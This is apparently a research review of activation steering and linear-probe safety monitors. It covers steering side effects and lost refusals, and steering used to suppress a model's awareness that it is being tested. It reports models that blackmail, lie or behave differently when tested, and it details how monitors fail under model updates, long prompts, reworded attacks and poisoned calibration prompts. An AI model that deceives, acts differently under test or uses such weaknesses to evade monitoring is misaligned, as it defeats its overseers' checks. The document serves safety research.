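Zai and colleagues measured how much of a joint vector for two traits is missed by the sum of their single vectors. The traits were personality functions from Carl Jung's theory, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. Jung's scheme has little support in modern psychology, but the experiment only needs a set of scores. They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire. To get a vector for each function, they took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. They computed a joint vector for each pair of functions the same way,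 ranking the characters by the sum of both scores. They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single vectors that came closest to the joint vector.

With joint vectors scaled to length 1, the remainder that the weighted sum missed had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. It was about twice as long in each model when the sum used the vectors of two unrelated functions. A remainder of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of the joint vector's squared length, though Zai and colleagues call it substantial. The largest remainder in Llama was 0.65, or 42%, for introverted sensing with extraverted intuition.

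Some of that remainder is probably noise. Each vector was extracted from only 20 characters, so two vectors for the same function would differ somewhat if they came from different characters. Zai and colleagues did not measure this difference, which would have provided a noise floor. Characters who score high on both functions may also share other traits, which would add those traits to the joint vector even if the functions do not interact.

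In Llama, the joint vector for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition changed both questionnaire scores. But Zai and colleagues did not steer with the weighted sum for comparison, so it is unclear whether the part of the joint vector missing from the sum matters for behaviour. If it does, developers need examples of every combination they want to use. Ten behaviours have 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs.

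## Effects of steering on other safety-relevant behaviour

A developer who makes a chatbot more cheerful usually wants to leave its refusals, honesty and competence unchanged. Additive effects alone do not guarantee this, because a steering vector that overlaps with the direction driving refusal also changes refusal. Additivity does make side effects predictable, because a developer could measure a side effect at one steering strength and scale the result to other strengths.

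### Side effects across many behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They used five methods, some adding a vector and others removing a direction, and tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering sycophancy, moral judgement, political views, reasoning and other areas. They discarded steering settings that changed a model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, to exclude those that simply damage the model.

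Side effects were summarised as the root mean square of the changes in score outside the target area. They were largest for social behaviours such as sycophancy and for moral and political judgement, at more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. For reasoning, they stayed below 2%. Some individual changes were much larger. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on moral questions by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Without the filter, side effects often more than doubled.

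A root mean square gives most weight to large changes. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 points and the rest don't change, the root mean square is 10 points. Sampling noise also raises it, because squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. The main comparison was with unsteered models, not with models steered by random vectors, so these figures include both the effect of the particular direction and the effect of disturbing the model at all.

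In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) extracted difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations alone cannot explain the side effects.

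Many of these side effects reflect a single contrast between elaborate and terse answers, which explained about 64% of the variance in the table of effects. For example, a vector that makes a model take more initiative also tends to make it explain more and be less concise. But about half of the significant side effects changed little when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

The overlap between two steering vectors was a poor predictor of their side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't capture how side effects depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose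 more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Even if the effects of steering add, steering towards one behaviour can increase a second while steering towards the second decreases the first. Suppose the later layers multiply an added vector by a matrix W, and a linear score with weights r measures each behaviour. Steering with v₁ then changes behaviour 2 by r₂·(Wv₁), while steering with v₂ changes behaviour 1 by r₁·(Wv₂), and these two values can have different signs. Ong and colleagues estimated W and the weights from unsteered text alone. For the tenth of side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Across all side effects, the predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and test, whereas repeated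 measurements correlated at 0.79 or more. Linear predictions can therefore suggest which behaviours to check, but they are not accurate enough to replace measurement.

### Loss of refusal

Steering vectors made for harmless purposes can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors meant to encourage ready compliance or JSON output had this effect in Llama and Gemma models, even though the training data were benign. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 4% to 42%.

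In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards or away from self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, averaged over several ways of wording the requests to get past a model's safeguards.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
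|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steered, refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steered, learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Here too, the comparison between models depends on the output scale. Steering raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 11 percentage points in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, but it multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by 1.7 in Qwen and by 9 in Llama.

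Researchers disagree about whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the loss. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the two were correlated and that removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced the loss. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap and the measured effect on refusal. Li and Kasneci found that removing the refusal direction eliminated 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B but only 13–15% in the other two models. Overlap evidently contributes in some cases, but a low cosine with the refusal direction is not evidence that a vector is safe.

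Li and Kasneci got better results by optimising for a different direction, whose removal restored refusal while preserving the intended effect. They interpret this direction as the component of the steering vector that damages safety. But removing a unit direction b from the steering vector v is the same as adding a second steering vector, −(b·v)b. The optimisation rewarded refusal even above the unsteered level, and two of the three models gave fewer unsafe answers than they did without steering. The correction may therefore work partly by pushing towards refusal rather than by undoing whatever weakened it.

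Some steering does not affect refusal. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports unchanged refusals in three models, with average changes of at most a few hundredths of a point in factual fidelity and coherence. But the vectors also lacked their intended effect in OLMo and Qwen, where vectors for two competing ethical frameworks either moved the scores for both frameworks in the same direction or left them unchanged. A vector with few side effects may simply be weak, so side effects are hard to interpret unless researchers also report the intended effect.

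### Honesty and competence

Subtracting a deception vector can make a model more honest at one strength and less honest at another, which a fixed additive effect would rule out. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested deception vectors at several strengths against six random directions. Subtracting one vector, extracted from responses in which the model had deceived spontaneously, lowered the rate of deceptive omissions from 49.7% to 37.4% at a strength of 0.5. At 1.5, it raised the rate to 75.4%, above the 40.2–63.8% range for random directions. A developer who had tested only the lower strength would have expected the higher one to make the model more honest.

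*AntiPaSTO* (2026) adds a different control to a test of honesty steering: questions about arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red. Honesty should not affect these answers, so any change counts against the method.

Studies disagree about how much steering harms competence, probably in large part because they steer at different strengths. Siu and colleagues measured small changes in reasoning, using settings that had passed their filter. But in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, steering against unwanted traits that a model had acquired in fine-tuning also made it less intelligent. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compared this approach, which steers the model during use, with adding the vector only during fine-tuning. Both reduced hallucination to its original level, but steering during use substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while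 steering during fine-tuning largely preserved them. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that this comparison did not test refusal.

### Steering to suppress evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Researchers therefore also use steering to suppress the model's internal signs of this awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company built vectors from SAE features and from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was real or fictional. Steering with these vectors made the model mention being tested less often.

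With the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system's operator, according to passages thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than tests had indicated. Alternatively, it suggested, noticing something test-like could be part of how the model recognises misuse, and would then protect against misuse in deployment too.

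Both explanations assume that the vector acts on misbehaviour through evaluation awareness. The experiment measures only a total:

total change = change through awareness + change by any other route

If the vector also weakens refusal directly, misbehaviour will rise even in a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

A replication by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that steering can have large effects on behaviour through routes other than evaluation awareness. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the work, that the team applied Anthropic's method to the open model GLM-5 in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. A control vector, made from the difference between two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as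 much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many remarks about being tested.

Those remarks make the result harder to interpret, because the book vector may have affected blackmail by changing awareness. Either way, the result shows that one cannot tell from a vector's label what it will do to a model. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real changes in behaviour under evaluation.

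The book result is compatible with the tiny effect of random directions in Ong and colleagues' experiment. A random direction is spread over thousands of dimensions, so very little of it lies along the directions that later layers respond to, while the difference between two real sentences is concentrated in directions the model uses. Vectors from unrelated sentences are therefore a stricter control than random directions. A convincing test would use many of them, since any one could have an unusual effect by chance.

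Controls can also be too similar to the target. One method recomputes the steering vector after randomly flipping the signs of the training differences. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that the resulting controls can stay partly aligned with the target. If each difference has a cosine of 0.5 with the target and is otherwise random, the signs rarely balance exactly, so the average of the flipped differences typically still has a cosine of around 0.5 or −0.5 with the target. More training pairs do not help, because the average's component along the target shrinks at the same rate as the rest of it.

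Two further experiments show that a vector's label can be misleading. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming, so a rise under the scheming features is not specific evidence of scheming. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* found that a vector for grading by a machine instead of a person made a model more misaligned in scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage, but not in one involving blackmail. A commenter on the post tested separate vectors for the evaluator and the grading criterion. The evaluator vector raised a power-seeking score from 19 to 42, the criterion vector lowered it to 13, and a random vector raised it to 24.

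A stronger control uses a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. A steering vector taken from the model before this training made the trained model write code in tests as it did in deployment. This is good evidence that steering can reveal behaviour hidden by a model's awareness of being tested. The vector could still have suppressed type hints without affecting that awareness, which researchers could check by applying it to a model that uses type hints in both tests and deployment. Type hints also have little to do with refusal, so the same vector might still weaken refusal directly.

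*Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for calm or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer aiming for a relaxed tone would have little reason to expect more destructive actions.

### Steering in audits for bias

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used steering to test whether models' decisions depend on gender or race. They removed explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompt, set the activation's component along the attribute's direction to a neutral value, and then added the attribute's steering vector at strengths from −1 to 1. They measured the model's sensitivity as the slope of its decision against steering strength. They applied this method to simulated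 court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions.

In credit scoring, Llama-3.1-8B was 0.7 percentage points less likely to rate applicants as bad risks when the prompt described them as female rather than male. Steering gave an estimate of 5.1 points. To check that estimate, Cyberey and colleagues used first names in the prompts instead of stating gender. With names used almost only by one gender, the difference was 4.3 points. Names can also suggest age or social class, but the closeness of the two estimates gives some independent support to the steering result.

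They also checked whether steering changed how the model used other information, such as credit history. For each variable they computed a Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output that the variable explains on its own. Steering changed the leading indices by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07.

This check can detect interactions but not interference. Suppose the gender vector overlaps with a direction for bad credit and adds 0.5 to every applicant's score. The model now rates every applicant as a worse risk, for a reason that may have nothing to do with gender. Each variable still explains the same share of the variation, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how the scores vary. Comparing the slope with those from many unrelated vectors of the same length would help detect the interference.

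Cyberey and colleagues also repeated the audit with vectors from a second dataset and got similar results for most models. Two vectors with a cosine of around 0.7 or 0.8 share any unwanted component in their common part, so agreement between their results is weak evidence that either vector isolates the attribute. The results differed more when the vectors were less similar. For Saul-7B, a legal model, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.58 and came from different layers, and the effect of race on convictions was 19.7 points with one and 4.6 with the other.

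### Models that detect steering

Models can also be trained to detect steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a concept vector had been added to their activations and to name the concept. On 121 concepts absent from training, detection rates ranged from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Before this training, the models reported detection at most 8.1% of the time. When no vector was added, none of the trained models gave a false positive in the main test, though one had false-positive rates of 4–6% when the researchers varied the token position.

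Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. Steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the trained models than in the originals, perhaps partly because the trained models stayed fluent at steering strengths that made the originals incoherent.

Some models can detect injected vectors without special training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma3-27B with vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread and justice. At a strength of 2, the ordinary chat model detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. Removing its refusal direction increased detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, so an intervention on refusal also changed how the model responded to injections. The version from before chat training could not detect injections, since it reported one about 40% of the time whether or not a vector had been injected.

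This reaction is not part of the injected concept's meaning, since a vector for bread should make the model talk about bread, not report a disturbance. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances along many different directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

The response can also be non-linear. For 23.3% of the sampled pairs of readily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the concepts and when they subtracted it. A linear score would have moved in opposite directions. In the second-order formula for f(h + u), reversing u changes the sign of g·u but leaves ½uᵀHu the same, so curvature can produce the same reaction in both cases.

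If a model detects a steering vector and reacts to it, this could distort a safety evaluation, because the difference between the steered and unsteered runs would include that reaction as well as the effect of the concept. Random vectors may not correct for this, since one of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained models correctly ignored random noise 94% of the time. Concept vectors that the model detects equally often would be better controls. In the worst case, a model could take the injection as a sign of a test, which would defeat the purpose of a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. However, both papers mostly told the model about possible injections and asked whether it detected one. Detection was less reliable when the question didn't hint at an injection, and neither experiment shows that models change their behaviour spontaneously after detecting one.

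### What steering does to a monitor

Steering also affects an activation monitor that reads the model while it is being steered. If the monitor's probe reads the same layer after the vector has been added, its score changes from w·h + b to

w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + b + α(w·v)

With α = 8 and w·v = 0.3, steering raises the monitor's score by 2.4. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm above 0 and a harmless request normally scores −1.5. With steering, the same request scores 0.9 and triggers an alarm. If w·v were −0.3, steering would lower a harmful request's score from 1.5 to −0.9, and the monitor would miss it.

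This shift is exact because the probe is linear, whether or not the model encodes concepts additively. An engineer can easily correct it by reading the activation before adding the vector, subtracting 2.4 from the score, or raising the threshold by 2.4. These corrections remove only the constant shift. When the model writes its own text, steering can also change which words it writes, and the monitor should respond to those words as usual.

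The formula no longer gives the full shift at a later layer, because the layers in between also respond to the vector, in ways that depend on the prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the total change they produced. By layer 41, the injected vector had a cosine of only 0.44 with that change. A linear map plus a constant, fitted to other concepts, predicted the change with a cosine of 0.85. This prediction still misses about 28% of the change by squared length, and a monitor's probe may be sensitive to the missing part.

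An engineer therefore has to measure the scores again at the monitor's layer, using harmful and harmless examples with and without steering. Suppose the average score without steering is −3 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. If steering changes these averages to −1 and 5, both have risen by 2, and raising the threshold by 2 restores the monitor. If steering changes them to −1 and 2, the interaction is 2 − 3 − (−1) + (−3) = −3, so the gap between the averages has shrunk from 6 to 3, and changing the threshold can't widen it again.

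## Linear probes as safety monitors

Steering is one of many changes that can occur after engineers train a monitor. Users write longer prompts, companies update the model, and attackers find unexpected wordings. Whether a linear score remains reliable depends on whether the change shifts all scores together or alters how the score varies with harm.

### How engineers build a monitor

An activation monitor needs labelled examples, a layer to read, a rule for pooling over tokens, and a threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built one to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They used GPT-4o to generate training examples describing high-stakes and low-stakes situations, and removed the ambiguous ones. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label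 from words such as "trivial", because a probe might learn to detect those words instead of the stakes. They compared layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

A linear probe scores each token, but the monitor has to make one decision about the whole text. It can use the average score, the highest score, the last token's score or a weighted average. An attention probe learns the weights from the activations. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, attention probes and averages worked best, while the last token's score was consistently poor. The monitor is linear in the activations if it uses a plain average, but not if it uses a maximum or learned weights.

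To set the threshold, engineers often score many harmless requests and choose the value that 1% of them exceed. That 1% is the false-positive rate, and the share of harmful requests above the threshold is the detection rate. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Linear probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

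### What a linear score can express

In one case a linear score is the best possible detector. Suppose the activations for harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The terms that are quadratic in h then cancel, and the log-odds of harm are exactly

w·h + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the difference in means reweighted by the inverse covariance. The reweighting also corrects for overlap between concepts. No other detector that uses the same activations can catch more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate.

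Additive encoding makes equal covariance more likely. If harm adds the same vector to every request, and the other concepts vary in the same way in both groups, the harmful activations are a shifted copy of the harmless ones, with the same covariance. If harm interacts with other concepts, its contribution varies between requests, so the covariances generally differ. The log-odds then include the term ½hᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)h, which a linear score omits.

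Many monitors have to detect a combination of concepts. Suppose a request is harmful only if it both concerns a dangerous topic and expresses harmful intent, and let x and y measure how strongly it does each. The score x + y − 1.5 should then be positive for harmful requests only.

| Request | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about baking | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| A question about the history of nerve gas | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
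| A plan to humiliate a colleague | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A request for help with a nerve gas attack | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A doctor's detailed questions about treating nerve gas victims | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score classifies the first four requests correctly but raises a false alarm on the fifth. Different weights would not help, because the weight on x must be positive to separate the attack from the plan to humiliate a colleague. With a positive weight, a strong enough topic will push the score above any threshold even without harmful intent.

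Real monitors raise more false alarms on harmless requests about dangerous topics than on ordinary requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of monitors for cyber-attacks. A linear probe flagged 1.05% of ordinary requests but 11.4% of legitimate security questions, such as how a famous breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14.1% of the security questions. The security questions are evidently hard for other reasons too, so the probe's false alarms are weak evidence that linearity is the problem.

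Lying is harder still for a linear probe to detect, because it is an exclusive-or of belief and report. Let x be 1 if an agent believes its task succeeded, and y be 1 if it reports success. The agent lies when exactly one of them is 1, so a linear probe cannot detect the lie from x and y alone. The probe can detect it only if the model has already computed whether they differ and stored the result.

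### Shifts and interactions

A change of conditions can shift every probe score equally, as a steering vector would, which preserves the ranking but leaves the threshold in the wrong place. If harm and the new conditions interact, the gap between harmful and harmless scores changes and can reverse.

In the table below, scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold stays at 2.33.

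| Change | Harmless average | Harmful average | False positives | Detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | −1.3 | 1.7 | 0.01% | 27% | 0.98 |
| Effect of harm halves | 0 | 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |
| Effect of harm reverses | 0 | −1.5 | 1% | under 0.01% | 0.14 |

Moving the threshold repairs the second and third rows completely. In the fourth row it can only trade missed attacks for false alarms.

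A constant shift alone cannot explain a fall in AUROC, but the fall does not prove that concepts interact. Other concepts may vary more in the new data and add noise to the score. A concept that accompanied harm in training may also appear without harm in the new data. Either change can lower AUROC even if every concept adds perfectly.

### Probes after model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a company updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They trained linear probes for harmful prompts on open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to a later version. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

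The largest increase came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version, with false positives rising from 1.01% to 15.12% and detection from 40% to 79%. When the chat version was updated, detection fell from 74% to 37%. An engineer who monitored only AUROC would have missed both changes; in the second, AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

These failures resemble constant shifts, but the spread of the scores also changed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-positive rate from the change in the average harmless score. The estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 73% of 63 comparisons, and in 90.5% when they included the change in spread. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed appreciably, the figures were 41% and 77%. Shifting or stretching all scores equally preserves their ranking, so a new threshold can correct for both changes.

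Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts in nine comparisons, and each time the false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target value. Detection did not always recover fully. For the first Mistral update, it was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. Engineers also have to protect the stored prompts. If an attacker replaces ten of them with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold ends up above the scores of all the harmless ones, and the monitor catches less than 2% of harmful prompts.

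Some updates do damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for harmful prompts, high stakes, private data and refusal, then changed the two underlying models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private data were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC loss across all updates was only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of ten percentage points.

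A constant shift cannot explain these losses, but the losses do not show that concepts interact within a model either. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 damaged monitors in a separate test. Both results would be expected if the two versions store concepts by addition but along different directions.

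Shire and Kim saw much less damage to the ranking, perhaps because they averaged activations over a prompt's tokens while Duan used only the last token's. They also tested mostly publicly released models, whereas Duan fine-tuned the models for the experiment.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues faced a different problem when they built probes for Gemini. Users can give Gemini prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training probes on such prompts takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by surrounding requests with computer code.

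| Monitor | False positives, short | False positives, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

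Averaging token scores explains the first row. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and an attack consists of 20 tokens that score 10. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the attack raises the average from −1 to 1.2. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it raises the average only to −0.978, a change that ordinary variation between prompts would hide. The attack's effect on the pooled score therefore interacts with the prompt's length, and no practical threshold can correct for that. This interaction comes from the pooling rule and would occur even if the model encoded every concept additively.

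Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but gives long prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The moving-average probe had a similar weakness, and it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

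The selected probe is a compromise that passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over ten-token windows, and takes the highest average. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, cutting missed attacks to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Neither probe solved the problem of attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

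### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

A monitor can rank requests well and still miss many harmful ones. The best probe in the study by McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but it detected only 43% of high-stakes requests at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. These rates are unsurprising, since two normal distributions with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.95 give a detection rate of 50% at that false-positive rate.

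Part of the remaining gap came from the training data. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the monitor's ranking, and with more examples it outperformed every prompted language model in the comparison.

Monitors for agents have less room for false alarms because agents take many steps on their own. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that if a monitor has a 5% false-positive rate at each check, a harmless task with ten independent checks triggers an alarm 40% of the time. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the results of an agent's tools contain malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms per task it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. The standard was strict, since a task counted as having an alarm if any of ten attempts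 raised one, and Gao had planned for at least 40 cases of obedience. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19–20% on new tasks.

Because harmful requests are rare, a monitor's false alarms can far outnumber its correct detections. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. A monitor that detects 43% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Companies therefore use probes mainly to decide which requests to examine more closely.

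### Monitors in use

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system that Anthropic uses with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers as the model generates text. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The system then combines the log-odds from the two, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

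The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the log-odds over 16 tokens and gave more weight in training to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then score a harmless beginning as harmless without a penalty.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system added about a fortieth of the computation needed to check every exchange with an earlier classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the combined system and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. On about 7,000 stored attempts to get past the safeguards, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks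 at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats. This was almost as good as the Haiku classifier, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Kramár and colleagues report that Google has also deployed probes against cyber-attacks in Gemini, informed by their findings. In their tests, sending only the 8% of requests where the probe was unsure to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

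### Deception probes

Deception is harder to monitor than harmful requests, because the same answer can be honest or a lie depending on what the model believes. The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Shire and Kim report that in one model the probe separated deceptive answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.998. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it missed 4% of the deceptive ones in one dataset.

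Later tests were less encouraging. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) introduced Liars' Bench, which tests detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in the subject of the lie. They found that detectors often failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a mixture that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives the probes' AUROC at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

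| Type of lie | Linear probe, 20% depth | Linear probe, 66% depth | Trained on the same type, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have a property, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

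An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A constant shift cannot produce this reversal. The last column shows that the activations contain a usable linear signal for each type of lie. The comparison is not exact, because the probes in that column read activations after a follow-up question asking whether the previous answer was deceptive.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared models told to lie with models trained to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was close to chance on the trained liars, with a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it lied, reached 0.65. The various detectors had scored 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies. A language model that read the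 trained liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected these models because they revealed their lies in that reasoning.

Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so it cannot distinguish a shift in a probe's scores from a change in their ranking. The study's own probe still worked well when instructions produced the same kind of lie, and failed only after training. Fine-tuning can shift a probe's scores without changing their order, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. AUROC for the same models would show how much, because it depends only on the ranking.

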